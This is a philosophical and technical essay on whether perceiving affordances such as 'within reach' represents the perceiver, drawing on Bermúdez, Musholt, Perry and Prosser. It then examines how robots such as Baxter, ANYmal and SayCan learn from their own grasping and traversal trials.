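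Brewer also argued that a practical grasp can be far more sophisticated than Campbell's rat suggests. Even the rat has to treat the images of a lamp that it gets from different parts of the pool as coming from one lamp, or it couldn't compare how far it was from the lamp in each place. Brewer imagined a species whose young change their scent according to whether they are hungry or distressed, and whose parents respond by feeding or comforting them. The parents would be sensitive to how a young animal's past affects its present condition without ever reflecting on it. However complicated such behaviour becomes, it need not turn into reflection. Campbell accepted that there is a range of such cases, so he can't define reflective grasp by its complexity and has to rely on its detachment from action.

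Brewer recorded one objection from Campbell, about the representation of time. Brewer had imagined female monkeys that leave their group a fixed period after puberty to look for a mate, and suggested that they keep track of a particular past time. Campbell replied that they keep track only of a phase in a repeatable cycle. His objection doesn't help answer the question about use and content.

The lecture does contain the beginning of a reply to Brewer, who asked what practical significance could add once we grant that a representation is genuinely spatial. Campbell could say that we have no right to grant this until we look at how the animal uses the representation. If the signals in the rat's brain never affected where it swam, why should we say that they represent its distance from the lamp rather than, say, how bright the lamp looks? This seems to me a good reply, but it would show only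 that practical use can help give a representation its spatial content. Brewer's objection still stands against the claim that a person who starts to reflect on the same streets thereby represents them differently.

### Does the objection apply to "within reach"?

The thoughts "The cup is within reach" and "The cup is 70 centimetres away" differ in content, not just in use, because content determines what would make a thought correct. For the girl at the table, the first thought is mistaken and the second is correct, whatever she does with either. Brewer's objection doesn't affect this difference in content.

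Detached reasoning is a problem for the view that direct implications for action are enough to pick out causally indexical content. A detective may reason that because a poisoned cup was within reach of only one suspect, that suspect must have moved it. He has no intention of reaching for anything, and his thought isn't causally indexical because it concerns the suspect's arm rather than his own. But if he reasons in the same detached way about a cup that was within his own reach, he may be using the same content that would otherwise have led him to pick the cup up. So causally indexical content can have implications for action even if the subject doesn't put it to practical use every time.

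Two contents are harder to tell apart when they agree almost all the time. Suppose an animal has an arm 75 centimetres long and a brain signal that comes on whenever food is within 75 centimetres, making the animal reach out. The signal might mean "within 75 centimetres" or "within reach", and as long as the arm stays the same, both are correct on the same occasions (leaving aside obstacles). Then an injury reduces the animal's reach to 60 centimetres. The signal comes on for food at 70 centimetres, and the animal reaches out and misses. If the signal means "within 75 centimetres", it was correct and the error was in how the animal used it, but if it means "within reach", the signal was mistaken.

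We can't settle this by watching a single successful reach. It would help to know whether, after a few misses, the signal starts to come on only for food within 60 centimetres. If it does, this is some evidence that the signal's job all along was to show what the animal could reach. If it doesn't, "within 75 centimetres" becomes more plausible, although a signal can have a job and do it badly. Either way, we are determining content by use, as Campbell would want, but that use includes how the signal came about and how it changes after failure, as well as the movement it triggers.

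An animal's reach can change through growth, injury or the use of a tool, and this changes which of its representations of things as "within reach" are correct. So "within reach" is special in more than its psychological role, even though each animal's representations always have that animal as their subject. Millikan, by contrast, held that first-person thoughts are special only in their psychological role.

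An animal may therefore need to track how far it can reach without ever needing to track *who* is reaching. This helps explain why Campbell thought a creature could do without first-person thought here, although José Luis Bermúdez holds that such perception can already have nonconceptual first-person content.

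## Does perceiving an affordance represent the perceiver?

Bermúdez argued in *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998) that perceiving an affordance does represent the perceiver. The paradox arises if we explain self-conscious thought as mastery of the word "I". To master the word, a speaker has to understand that he is referring to himself when he uses it, and this already requires the ability to think of someone as himself, which is what needed explaining. Bermúdez tried to avoid the paradox by looking for simpler states that are already first-person but require neither language nor concepts, and he thought he had found some in ordinary perception.

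The philosopher Kristina Musholt, one of his critics, lists the three marks of such states in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* (2015). They refer to the subject non-accidentally, they bear directly on action, and they are immune to error through misidentification, which means they can't go wrong by picking out the wrong person. When Perry's shopper glares at his own reflection, his thought lacks the first mark because it refers to him only by accident.

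### From possibilities for action to "I"

In chapter 5 of the book, Bermúdez applied this idea to affordances. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To perceive an affordance is to perceive a possibility for one's own action.
2. Such a perception bears directly on what one does, just as beliefs that one would express with "I" do.
3. Those beliefs bear directly on action because their content is first-person.
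4. So perceiving an affordance has first-person content too.
5. Infants and animals perceive affordances without having a concept of themselves, so this first-person content is nonconceptual.

(He also required that we be unable to explain the creature's behaviour without crediting it with representations.)

The first premise can mean that a woman who sees a gap as passable sees something that is in fact a possibility for her or, more strongly, that she sees it *as* a possibility for her. The weaker reading doesn't entail the stronger one, just as someone can see the oldest house in a street without seeing it as the oldest. Nobody in this dispute denies the weaker reading. The stronger one comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the argument has to reach the conclusion from the weaker reading and the other premises.

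The second premise is plausible. A woman who sees a cup as within reach needs no further information about herself before she stretches out a hand. Campbell would agree, although he took this to show only that she has a practical grasp of her relation to the cup.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Mitchell, in *Self-Locating Content in Visual Experience and the 'Here-Replacement' Account*, finds something close to it in both Bermúdez and Susan Hurley, who claimed that only perceptions with first-person content can preserve the link between what we perceive and what we do. Perry's supermarket example supports the claim for beliefs, since the shopper stopped only once he thought of the culprit as "I". But he can have beliefs about many people, including himself, so a belief has to specify which person it is about before it can guide his action. A perception of a mug as graspable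 may guide action just as directly without having to specify a person.

Millikan gives the example of someone who hears "Close the door, please" and knows who is supposed to close it, although no word in the sentence refers to the listener. People also leave themselves out when they talk to themselves, as in "And now to bed." If a request can guide a particular person without mentioning them, we need a further reason to think that a perception can't guide a perceiver without representing them.

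### The weather in Z-land

The main alternative to Bermúdez's view comes from Perry's *Thought without Representation* (1986). In *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, Prosser (2015) retells Perry's example of the people of Z-land, who spend their whole lives in one place and never think about any other, so they have no use for the word "here". The weather in Z-land settles whether they are right when they say "It is raining now". If one of them said the same thing somewhere else, its truth would depend on the weather there.

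Rain is a relation between a time and a place, which we could write as *Rain*(*t*, *p*). The Z-landers use only *Rain*(*t*). Perry called Z-land an unarticulated constituent of what they say, meaning that the truth of their statement depends on it although no part of the statement stands for it.

"Within reach" may work the same way. Its correctness condition, *d*(*s*, *x*) ≤ *r*(*s*), includes the subject *s* twice, once for her distance from the cup *x* and once for her reach. But her perception might represent only *Reachable*(*x*), which has no place for *s*.

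Mitchell imagines trying to lift a heavy piece of furniture. He drops it and complains that it is too heavy, but then his brother picks it up easily, and he learns that things are heavy only in relation to somebody's strength. This discovery doesn't settle whether the furniture felt "heavy" or "heavy-for-me", because a property can be relational without feeling relational, and "heavy" explains just as well why he dropped it. Mitchell adds that we could describe the case in terms of affordances and get the same result, that he experiences the furniture as not liftable rather than as not liftable for him.

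Musholt applies Perry's idea to the self. She argues that perception carries information about where the subject is and what she can do, but doesn't represent this information as being about the subject. Its connection to her is implicit in the mode of the experience, for example in her seeing a cup rather than reading about it. Since the subject always perceives the world from her own perspective, representing whose perspective it is would burden her mind for no benefit. François Recanati defended a similar position in *Perspectival Thought* (2007), but Musholt thinks he left out how we get from such perceptions to explicit thoughts about ourselves.

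The point about burden shows only that a perceiver could do without a representation of herself, and living things often have more than they strictly need. It gives us a reason not to posit such a representation without evidence, but we might still find that evidence.

Prosser also argues that it isn't clear what "unarticulated" means outside language. We can check whether any word in a sentence refers to Z-land, but an experience has no words to check. We might ask instead whether the perceiver is present in what the experience is like, though that is hard to judge even for ordinary objects. When we look at a cat behind railings, we seem to see a whole cat, although the railings hide parts of it. The philosopher John Schwenkler has suggested that the perceiver could be present in her experience in a similar way.

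Prosser himself proposes counting the pieces of information that a judgment requires. I need two heights to judge that Smith is taller than Jones, and two locations to judge that Smith is near Jones. But to judge simply that Smith is near, I need only his distance. I don't also have to find out my own location and compare it with his. Prosser calls a representation like this "first-person redundant", and he thinks that feeling something as heavy is another example. I can judge that a suitcase is heavy just by lifting it, but to judge that it is heavy for my grandmother, I have to compare its weight with her strength.

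### The ball and the drum

Leaving out the perceiver is harder when things move. Mitchell's main example is a golf ball flying towards you as you stand on the fairway. Moving towards is a relation between two things, so the experience seems to need a second term besides the ball. Neither "the ball is moving towards somewhere" nor "the ball is moving towards someone" would give you a reason to duck, so the natural suggestion is "the ball is moving towards *me*".

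Mitchell considers replacing this with "the ball is approaching", but rejects it because a ball can also approach the green. That reason seems insufficient. A flag can be in front of the clubhouse as well as in front of you, yet Mitchell allows that you may see it simply as "in front", without a second term. It is not obvious why "approaching" would need one.

His preferred solution keeps the second term but makes it a place. You see the ball as moving towards *here*. This "here" is a nonconceptual counterpart of the word and refers to the region around the perceiver. It explains why you duck as well as "me" would. He borrows the idea from Christopher Peacocke, who describes imaginary creatures that represent things in relation to here and now but never in relation to themselves.

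"Here" would be less help with a mug, because whether you can grasp it depends on your hand span as well as your location, and "here" specifies only a location. But "graspable", like "heavy", doesn't obviously need a second term. The ball is therefore a harder case than most affordances for those who deny that perception represents the perceiver.

Schwenkler's example is even harder. A person sits motionless in a rotating drum. At first she sees the drum turning around her, but after a while it seems to her that the drum has stopped and she is turning. The drum's motion relative to her is the same throughout, so the change is apparently in what her experience represents as moving, first the drum and then *her*.

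Musholt replies that the perceiver may simply be experiencing motion in a special way, in which people only ever experience their own motion. Mitchell says that it first seems to her that her surroundings are spinning relative to here, and then that here is spinning relative to her surroundings. He concedes that a region of space can't spin, but thinks it could still appear to. On his account, though, here can seem to spin with her in a drum and, as he also proposes, move down the street when she goes for a walk. Since here moves as she does, "here" looks very much like a term for her.

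The drum is probably the best evidence that some visual experience represents the perceiver, but it is evidence about the experience of motion. We can't infer from it that a person sitting still who sees a mug as graspable represents herself as well as the mug.

### Could she be wrong about who can reach the cup?

Suppose a man sees a muddy coat in a shop mirror and concludes, "I've got mud on my coat." If the coat belongs to the customer next to him, he is right that somebody's coat is muddy but wrong about whose. Now suppose a woman sees a cup as within reach and judges, "I can reach that cup." She may be wrong about the distance or about her arm. But given how the cup appears to her, she could hardly think that somebody can reach it and still wonder whether that person is her. Unlike the man's judgement, hers is immune to error through misidentification.

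Musholt thinks that this immunity counts against Bermúdez. She argues that if the woman's perception represented her, it could presumably also misrepresent her, and a judgement based on it could then be about the wrong person. If no part of the perception stands for anybody, it can't misidentify anyone. When the woman judges "I can reach that cup", she adds the concept of herself to information that could only have concerned her, without having to work out who she is. So the perception itself isn't immune to misidentification, because the notion doesn't apply to something that identifies no one.

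In the comments below Musholt's post, Schwenkler asked whether her argument was meant to show that people on his side couldn't possibly explain the immunity of such judgements, or only that they had an additional thing to explain. Musholt answered that her book made the stronger claim, but that she wasn't certain she had a convincing argument for it. She still didn't see how his side could rule out misrepresentation of the self.

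Peacocke holds that a perceptual state can refer to whoever is in it without presenting her in any further way, such as by her appearance. The word "I" works like this in speech. A speaker who says "I" doesn't have to work out which person she is, so she can't pick out the wrong one. Musholt has to accept something similar for the judgement "I can reach that cup", which certainly represents the person making it but is still immune to this error. So representing oneself doesn't always carry a risk of misidentifying oneself. We should expect the judgement to be immune whether the perception leaves the perceiver out or refers to her automatically. Musholt's explanation, that the perception leaves her out, is simpler, but the other remains possible.

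Meeks (2001), in *How Primitive is Self-Consciousness?*, raises a different objection to Bermúdez, based on proprioception, the sense of where our own limbs are. Bermúdez had pointed out that proprioception gives each of us information only about our own body. Meeks argues that a proprioceptive state must be able to misrepresent if it is to represent anything. If it can be wrong about what is the case but never about whom it concerns, it needs one part for the subject and another for the property, to keep the two kinds of error separate. But a state with such parts begins to look conceptual. Meeks concludes that Bermúdez must give up either the requirement that these states be immune to error about whom they concern or the sharp line between conceptual and nonconceptual content.

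Musholt's view avoids this dilemma. A state that represents only that an arm is bent can be wrong about the arm but not about whose arm it is, because it doesn't represent whose arm it is. Bermúdez can't use this solution, since he wants the state to represent its subject. He could instead follow Meeks's suggestion to drop immunity for such simple states and rely on their direct bearing on action. The case for first-person content would then depend even more on the third premise.

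Immunity was also a topic in a 2026 issue of the journal *Theoria* on Bermúdez's work. *The philosophy of José Luis Bermúdez* (Simpson and Valente, 2026) introduces the nine papers and his replies. One of the papers, *Self-consciousness, ψ and φ* (Serrahima, 2026), criticises his explanation of why judgements about one's own body are immune. Part of the background is that some people feel sensations in a part of their body that they say doesn't seem to be theirs. According to Simpson and Valente, Bermúdez conceded that he should revise his old account of how we ascribe bodily properties to ourselves. He wants to keep the idea that the self is elusive, roughly that we never come across it as one more item in experience, but the body is much less elusive. His concession concerns bodily awareness, and it doesn't settle whether someone who sees a mug as graspable represents herself.

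### What an agent needs in order to act

Millikan and Prosser disagree about whether there are "essential indexicals", but both deny that being indexical is what makes a thought useful for action.

Millikan argues that the relation that fixes what an indexical refers to needn't be one an agent can use. An undated postcard from Barcelona, signed by Alvin, might read "I am leaving for a few days in Rome." You would know how "I" is related to Alvin, since he wrote it, and how you are related to the card, since you are holding it, but together these relations wouldn't tell you where to find him. Conversely, the relations an agent does need to take into account, such as a thing's weight relative to her strength, don't fix the reference of any indexical.

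She also describes representations that both state a fact and direct behaviour. A beaver's tail splash, for example, indicates danger and sends other beavers under water. She thinks human intentions are like this too, and suspects that they don't routinely represent the person who has them, because they never guide anyone else. Seeing a mug as graspable could similarly register something about the mug and ready the hand without the perceiver first identifying herself.

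Prosser defends the claim that the mental states we indicate with "I", "here" and "now" are essential for ordinary action. He imagines a creature that lives on a line and catches its food by shooting out its tongue when the food is exactly one metre away. To predict this, an observer would have to find out the positions of both the food and the creature, but the creature only has to find out about the food. It could send out a sound and respond when the echo takes about six milliseconds to return. Seeing itself in a reflection would make no difference to how it caught its food.

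Prosser's main argument is a regress. Suppose Anna knows where a cup is only in a form that anybody in the room could share, as "the cup is to Anna's left". To use this knowledge, she would have to make Anna move, as anybody else would, and for that she would need to know how she is related to Anna. If she knows this too only in the shared form, as a relation between Anna and Anna, she needs further knowledge of the same kind, and so on. The regress ends only with a representation such as "the cup is to the left", which she can act on without first working out which person is Anna. Prosser writes the shared form as *R*(*S*, *o*) and the form she can act on as *R*({*S*}, *o*). Both concern the same relation between the subject *S* and the object *o*, but the second doesn't require her to pick herself out.

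Ian Waterman may come close to acting on himself in the roundabout way. At 19 he lost all sense of touch and proprioception below the neck, although he wasn't paralysed. He learned to move again by watching his limbs to see where they were, and found it very difficult.

The regress doesn't quite prove that nothing in Anna's perception stands for her, because it would also stop if she had an inner name for herself that was connected directly to her ability to move, like the one Millikan considers. But the name would add no information she needs, since the perception would guide her equally well without it.

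Prosser calls any first-person redundant representation a first-person representation. On that definition, Bermúdez's conclusion is correct, and seeing a cup as within reach has first-person content. But the regress is also a reason to reject his third premise. The perception can guide action directly because the subject doesn't have to identify herself in it, and it would still guide action directly if no part of it represented her.

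Perry points to an evolutionary advantage of this arrangement, which he calls efficiency. If you reach behind your back and scratch, you relieve your own itch, and anyone else who makes the same movement relieves theirs. Because the movement doesn't have to specify whose back to scratch, the same design can serve millions of animals.

### Whose body, and what it can do

These examples suggest that a system needs a part that stands for something only if that thing can vary and the system has to keep track of it. The Z-landers don't need a name for Z-land as long as they stay there, but they would if they started to travel. Millikan's bees need a dance that varies with the direction of the nectar, but not one that varies with the hive. A system might still contain such a part without needing it, but we would want independent evidence that it does.

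The perceiver's identity fails the variation test. Millikan remarks that she can imagine how things look from somewhere else, but can't perceive them from there. One of Musholt's commenters asked about an imaginary sense like proprioception that could inform a person about somebody else's limbs. Musholt replied that no such thing happens in our world and that she was explaining creatures who live in it. The variation test supports her reply, because we don't have to keep track of whose arm we are feeling, as we would if our nerves could connect us to several bodies.

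What a body can do changes as it grows, gets tired and takes up tools. A woman who picks up a stick but keeps to her old limit will ignore cups that she could now reach, so something in her has to change. She might update an estimate of her reach, or she might adjust separate thresholds for cups on the table, on the shelf and on the floor. The experiments on recalibration don't settle which method people use.

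Perceiving an affordance has to take account of even the perceiver's posture. Philosophers have often described the body as a zero-point, the fixed origin from which we perceive everything else as near or far, left or right. Gallagher, in *Why a perceptual zero-point amounts to nothing*, another paper in the *Theoria* issue, argues that there is no such point, because our eyes turn in a head that turns on a body that bends and walks. If you turn your head 40 degrees to the left to look at a cup, the cup is straight ahead of your nose but 40 degrees to the left of your chest. To reach for it accurately, you have to take account of the angle of your neck. Bermúdez replied, according to Simpson and Valente, that the question is what it is like to perceive *from* a zero-point, not whether we experience one. That may rescue the phrase as a description of experience, but the angle of the neck still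 varies, and reaching accurately still depends on it.

So we have good reason to expect perceivers to represent some facts about their own bodies. The drum fits this pattern too, because sometimes we move and sometimes our surroundings do, and it matters which. But a perceiver might represent such facts without representing herself. The temperature in Z-land changes every day, and the Z-landers have to keep track of it to know what to wear. They put up a thermometer and say "It's 12 degrees", still without naming Z-land. In the same way, a woman might represent a reach of 75 centimetres without representing whose reach it is.

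Bermúdez could answer that this is all the self-representation we should ask for in a creature without language. If an estimate of reach can only concern the animal that has it, and guides only that animal, then it is no accident that the estimate is about that animal. His opponents can accept this and still deny that the animal represents *itself* as having that reach. The disagreement is then about how much is required for first-person content, which further experiments on stairs and gaps won't resolve.

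The situation changes when someone has to think about what other people can do. A father who puts down a pan of hot soup has to judge whether his daughter can reach it, so the reach he judges is no longer always his own. At first he may need to mark only her reach as hers and can leave his own unmarked, just as a Z-lander who hears about storms abroad can still say "It's raining" about the weather at home without naming the place. But if he asks which of them can reach the pan, he is comparing himself with her, and he needs some way to represent himself as well as her.

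## How do robots learn from their own trials what they can do?

A robot that learns to grasp mugs by trying to grasp them uses only the results of its own attempts. Roboticists call this self-supervised learning, because the training labels come from the robot's own sensors rather than from a person who marks each attempt. The robot never has to judge anyone else's abilities, as a father does when he works out whether his daughter can reach the soup.

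### What the robot has to record

Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, worked out a formal account of what such a robot learns. They started from the idea that an affordance is a relation between an environment and an agent, and then replaced both terms with something more specific. In place of the environment they put an entity, which is whatever the robot senses before it acts. In place of the agent they put a behaviour, a routine such as lifting with the right hand. They also added an effect, the change that the robot senses afterwards. An affordance then has the form

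(effect, (entity, behaviour)).

Suppose a humanoid robot lifts a black can with its right hand. It stores (lifted, (black can, lift with right hand)), where "black can" is our name for a set of sensor readings. The robot can't predict anything from this single record. But if it also lifts a blue can, it can ignore the colour and store (lifted, (can of any colour, lift with right hand)), which it can use to predict what will happen with a green one. Şahin and colleagues call only this general relation an affordance. Robots can also generalise over behaviours. A robot that has learned that either hand will lift a can is able to use its left when its right is full.

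To group its records this way, the robot must be able to tell when two effects are the same. Its camera shows a red blob rising when it lifts a red can and a blue blob rising when it lifts a blue can, but it has to treat both as "lifted". Şahin and colleagues left this as an open problem. In the systems described below, engineers mostly avoid the problem by choosing a sensor reading that sorts every outcome into success or failure.

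The agent no longer appears in the formula. Şahin and colleagues argued that the behaviour implicitly stands for the robot's body, since it is the body that carries it out. That is true of any particular attempt, but two robots could run the same lifting routine with grippers of different widths, and the formula would describe both in the same way. The agent comes back when somebody else is watching. A person who sees a dog push a ball, and wants to predict what a mouse could do with it, needs a formula with a place for the animal:

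(effect, (agent, (entity, behaviour))).

Şahin and colleagues wondered whether a robot's entry for itself in that place was related to a concept of self, but thought it was too early to say.

Luis Montesano and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Object Affordances*, described a robot that learned probabilities by grasping, tapping and touching balls and boxes. From the results it learned how its actions *A*, features of the objects *F* (such as shape and size) and effects *E* (such as how an object moved) depend on one another. To predict an effect, it uses *P*(*E* | *A*, *F*), the probability of the effect given an action and an object's features, which again has no term for the robot itself. If 18 of 20 taps on small balls have made them roll, the robot can put the probability for the next small ball at about 0.9. It can also use what it has learned in other directions, for instance to choose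 an action that will probably make a given object roll.

### Seven hundred hours of grasping

When a robot learns to grasp, the entity is usually a camera image, the behaviour is a candidate grasp, and the effect is whether the gripper comes up holding something. *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2015) reports an early large-scale experiment of this kind. A two-armed robot called Baxter spent 700 hours trying to pick up objects from a cluttered table. People only switched it on and put out the objects.

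For each attempt, the robot photographed the table and chose a random point near an object and a random gripper angle. It lowered the gripper, closed it and raised it by 20 centimetres. A program then used the gripper's force readings to decide whether anything was between the fingers, and labelled the attempt a success or a failure. Of the 40,287 random attempts, 3,245 succeeded, about 8 per cent.

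The network received a small square of the image, centred on the point of the grasp. It produced 18 numbers, one for each gripper angle from 0 to 170 degrees in steps of ten. Each angle had its own number because a robot may be able to pick up a pen by gripping it across its width but not along its length. Each attempt tested only one angle, so the training program adjusted the network only for that angle.

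Pinto and Gupta then had the network choose the attempts. It scored 800 squares from the image of the table at all 18 angles, and the robot favoured grasps with high scores. Now 38 per cent of attempts succeeded. The failures were also more useful, because they included places that the network had wrongly rated as graspable. About 2,000 of these attempts improved the network more than 20,000 random ones had. In the final tests, the robot picked up 66 per cent of objects it had never seen.

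Baxter's gripper opened to 75 millimetres and closed only to 37, so it could not fit round an 80-millimetre box or hold a marker pen 20 millimetres thick. Attempts on either would normally be recorded as 0, with nothing to show that the box was too wide and the pen too thin. Another gripper might have picked up both.

Pinto and Gupta compared their network with some hand-written rules. One rule rejected any object narrower than the gripper's minimum width of 37 millimetres, so a programmer had to work out how wide that looked in the image and put the number into the rule. The best-tuned version of the rules correctly judged 62 per cent of test grasps, compared with 79.5 per cent for the network. The network never received a number for the minimum width, but it could learn the limit from its failures with thin objects. It didn't learn the gripper's limits perfectly, since some of its later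 attempts still failed on objects whose width didn't suit the gripper.

### Grasping in 2025 and 2026

Collecting 50,000 grasps in 700 hours is slow. In *GraspGen*, Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2025) used more than 53 million grasps, about 17 million for each of three grippers. They labelled about two thirds of these in a simulator, which puts a gripper round a virtual object and shakes it. A grasp counts as successful if the gripper still holds the object stably afterwards. For the suction gripper, they calculated the labels from a physical model instead.

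GraspGen uses two networks. The first proposes grasps by starting with random positions and orientations for the gripper and shifting them, over ten steps, towards ones that would suit the object's shape. The second estimates each proposed grasp's chance of success, given that shape. As with Baxter, the most useful failures for training came from the system's own choices. Murali and colleagues found that the first network's proposals went wrong in ways that their original examples of failed grasps didn't cover. For example, some overlapped slightly with the object, and others were far from it. So they ran the first network on about 7,000 objects, simulated 2,000 of its proposals for each, and trained the second network on the results.

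The trials use a simulated gripper that floats freely, without an arm, so strictly speaking they aren't the robot's own. The labels depend on the gripper but not on whether a particular robot could move it into place. Other software has to check that afterwards with an explicit model of the arm.

*GraspBench* (Basit, Poudel and Shafique, 2026) tested GraspGen and five competitors in simulation on four complete robots, each with its own arm, gripper and camera. GraspGen did best, with successful lifts in 73.1 per cent of 540 set-ups. But its success rate was 85.2 per cent on one robot and only 51.9 per cent on another with the same model of gripper. Basit and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the arm, because the cameras and controllers also differed. Still, the gap shows that a good estimate of whether a gripper could hold an object isn't necessarily a good estimate of whether a particular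 robot will pick it up.

A recent example of a robot learning from its own attempts comes from a car maker. In *Picking Bins Empty*, Töper, Yelvande and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm empty bins of 50 metal or plastic car parts. An experienced user first marked places to hold each part by hand, and the system kept a separate record for each of these grasps. It labelled every attempt by how far the gripper had closed. If the gripper had closed too far, the part must have slipped out. The system couldn't tell from the gripper's width whether the robot had picked up one part or two tangled together, so the researchers had to correct those labels themselves.

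The system ranks the grasps by the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for each success rate, roughly the highest rate consistent with the grasp's record so far. For a grasp that has never worked in *n* attempts, this is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), which is 0.79 after one failure and 0.66 after two. The system drops any grasp below 0.75, so it keeps a grasp that fails its first attempt but drops one that fails its first two. A grasp that is untried or has never failed gets the maximum of 1, and the system ranks these by their number of successes.

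If no grasp on the list is possible, perhaps because the part lies against the side of the bin, a network generates new ones. When the system has determined exactly how the part is lying, it adds the new grasp to the list and starts a record for it.

With only the hand-marked grasps, the arm got stuck and left about half the parts behind. With the whole system, it emptied all 30 bins. This doesn't show that learning helped, because the network that proposed new grasps could also empty every bin without learning anything. But the network alone succeeded in only 45.6 per cent of attempts, so it needed more than two attempts per part on average. The full system, when it started with hand-marked grasps, succeeded in between 84 and 92 per cent of attempts, depending on the part. It also did better than the network alone when it started with an empty list, which is clearer evidence that the records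 helped.

Factories can also do without this kind of learning. The system in *Pickalo* (2026) estimates the position and orientation of each object in the bin and plans its grasps from these estimates. It achieved success rates of 96 to 99 per cent on three kinds of object. Learning from trials is more attractive when nobody has an accurate model of the object, or of how a soft gripper will behave on contact.

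### Crossing ground

A robot that drives or walks usually sees the ground before it finds out what the ground is like. Suppose a wheeled robot photographs a patch of gravel three metres ahead and then drives over it. Its wheels turn far enough to carry it one metre, but it advances only 70 centimetres, so its slip is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A program then finds this patch in the photograph and labels it 0.3. After training on many image patches labelled this way, a network can estimate how much the robot would slip on gravel it hasn't reached yet. Engineers can use vibration or motor effort in place of slip.

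Şahin and colleagues used a simpler label in their own experiments. They put a wheeled robot in front of boxes, cylinders and spheres, first in a simulator and then in reality. The robot scanned the scene with a distance sensor and made one of seven movements, from a sharp left turn to a sharp right turn. It then checked its odometry, its own measurement of how far it had moved, to see whether anything had stopped it. A sphere that rolled away when the robot bumped into it counted as passable, whereas a system that merely avoided obstacles would have steered round it.

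After training on 2,000 random arrangements, the robot correctly judged whether it could pass in about 95 per cent of 1,000 new ones. Only about 1 per cent of the 35,100 numbers in each scan mattered for this judgement. In another experiment, the robot trained only with cylinders lying on their sides, which roll away if it hits them at the right angle. When tested on objects it had not trained with, it correctly judged every box and upright cylinder to be impassable and 83 per cent of spheres to be passable.

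Şahin and colleagues also gave their robot a version of Warren and Whang's test with gaps. They placed two boxes in front of it and varied the distance between them. The narrowest gap it classified as passable was about as wide as the robot itself. When they moved the gap to one side, so that it looked narrower from where the robot stood, the robot's classifications accounted for the difference.

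Şahin and colleagues' robot had a rule that connected certain patterns of distances with getting stuck. The rule matched the robot's width because the robot had learned it by bumping into things with a body of that width. The robot had no concept of a gap, an object or a width at any stage of its processing, so Şahin and colleagues denied that it was comparing the gap with its body, as anyone watching would conclude. They argued that an observer who finds a body-scaled judgement can conclude only that the agent acquired it by physically interacting with its surroundings.

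The robot shows that a simple body in a simple room can judge gaps using only a threshold set by experience, without an estimate of its own width. It doesn't show that people, such as the woman with 45-centimetre shoulders, judge gaps the same way. People adjust to blocks under their feet without practising the action they are judging, and Şahin and colleagues didn't test whether their robot could adjust to a similar change without practice. They also tested only one robot, whereas Warren and Whang compared people of different sizes.

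Walking robots now learn outdoors in much the same way. In *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, Jonas Frey and colleagues (2023) had a person steer a four-legged robot called ANYmal through a forest or a field. As the robot crossed a patch of ground, a program compared the speed it should have been going with its actual speed, and used the difference to label that patch in camera images taken earlier. After less than five minutes of this, the robot could identify which ground it could cross, and it went on to follow a footpath for 1.4 kilometres.

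This is useful for tall grass, which is hard to tell from a solid obstacle by shape alone, although ANYmal can walk straight through it. Once ANYmal has done so at nearly full speed, its program gives the pixels showing the grass a good label. A much smaller robot might get tangled in the same clump, and its program would then give those pixels a bad label.

### Useful and possible

So far the robot has known what to attempt, but if somebody asks it to clean up spilled coffee, it also has to decide which of its skills would help. A language model trained on text has plenty of information about spills but none about what this robot's arm can do. In 2022, researchers at Google combined the two kinds of information in a system called SayCan.

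SayCan chooses from a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, a language model estimates how likely the description is as the next step in carrying out the request. A second network, trained on attempts with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, uses the current camera image to estimate the chance that the robot would complete the skill from where it is. SayCan multiplies the two estimates and carries out the skill with the highest product. Then it adds that step to the plan and repeats the process.

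Suppose there is a mop in the corner, and a sponge and an apple on the counter. The mop is too heavy for the robot's arm.

| Skill | Useful | Possible for this robot | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mop | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The language model scores the mop highest and the robot is best at picking up the apple, but the product is highest for the sponge. Suppose the robot gets a stronger arm and the second network is retrained, which raises its estimate for the mop to 0.90. The product for the mop becomes 0.45, and the robot fetches the mop even though the language model's numbers haven't changed.

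Multiplying makes sense if we treat the result as the chance that the robot will both complete the skill and find that it helps. However, the result covers only the next step. If the sponge is in a closed drawer, the robot can't pick it up yet, and the plan works only if the language model gives a reasonably high score to opening the drawer.

Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, call SayCan an early milestone and describe its successors. Early planners like SayCan could not react when a step went wrong. Inner Monologue let the language model revise its plan by giving it reports of what had happened, descriptions of the scene and comments from people. Grounded Decoding reduced the need for a fixed list of skills. Newer planners such as PaLM-E and Gemini Robotics-ER use models that process images as well as text, so they can take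 the scene into account directly. Vision-language-action models produce the robot's movements themselves, based on what the robot sees and what someone has asked it to do.

A model of that last kind need not contain any number that corresponds to the third column of the table. The training data still affect what the robot attempts, but nobody can read off an estimate of how likely it is that this robot can lift the mop. SayCan is therefore unusually easy to study, even though better systems have replaced it. According to Song and colleagues, the problem it addressed remains, because plans that make sense in words can still be physically impossible for the robot.

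### The body behind the labels

Baxter, the wheeled robot, ANYmal and SayCan's second network all learned from results that depended on a particular body. Let *x* be what a robot senses before an attempt, *a* the action it tries, and *b* its body. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on all three, and partly on luck. But if every attempt comes from the same robot, *b* is always the same value, *b*₀. A network that receives only *x* and *a* can then still predict successes well, because it has learned how likely *a* is to work in situation *x* for a robot with body *b*₀.

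We can see the effect by mixing the data. Take one gripper that opens to 8 centimetres and another that opens to 12, and let each try to pick up a hundred mugs that are 9 centimetres wide and have no handles. The narrow gripper fails every time. Suppose the wide one always succeeds. If we train one network on all 200 attempts, without any information about which gripper made them, the best it can do for such a mug is to estimate a chance of one half. This is wrong for both grippers. If we train it on the wide gripper's attempts alone, it will correctly estimate a chance close to 1. The width of the gripper matters just as much in this case, but because it doesn't vary, the network doesn't need it. (Murali and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a separate set of grasps for each gripper. Some researchers instead train one network for several robots and describe each body to it.)

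These networks do receive some information about the body. Pinto and Gupta cut out squares one and a half times the size of the gripper as it appeared in the image. An object that filled the whole square was therefore always too wide to grasp, and the network could learn this without receiving a width in millimetres. The engineers had thus made the input body-scaled, but the network had no way to learn that the unit was the gripper.

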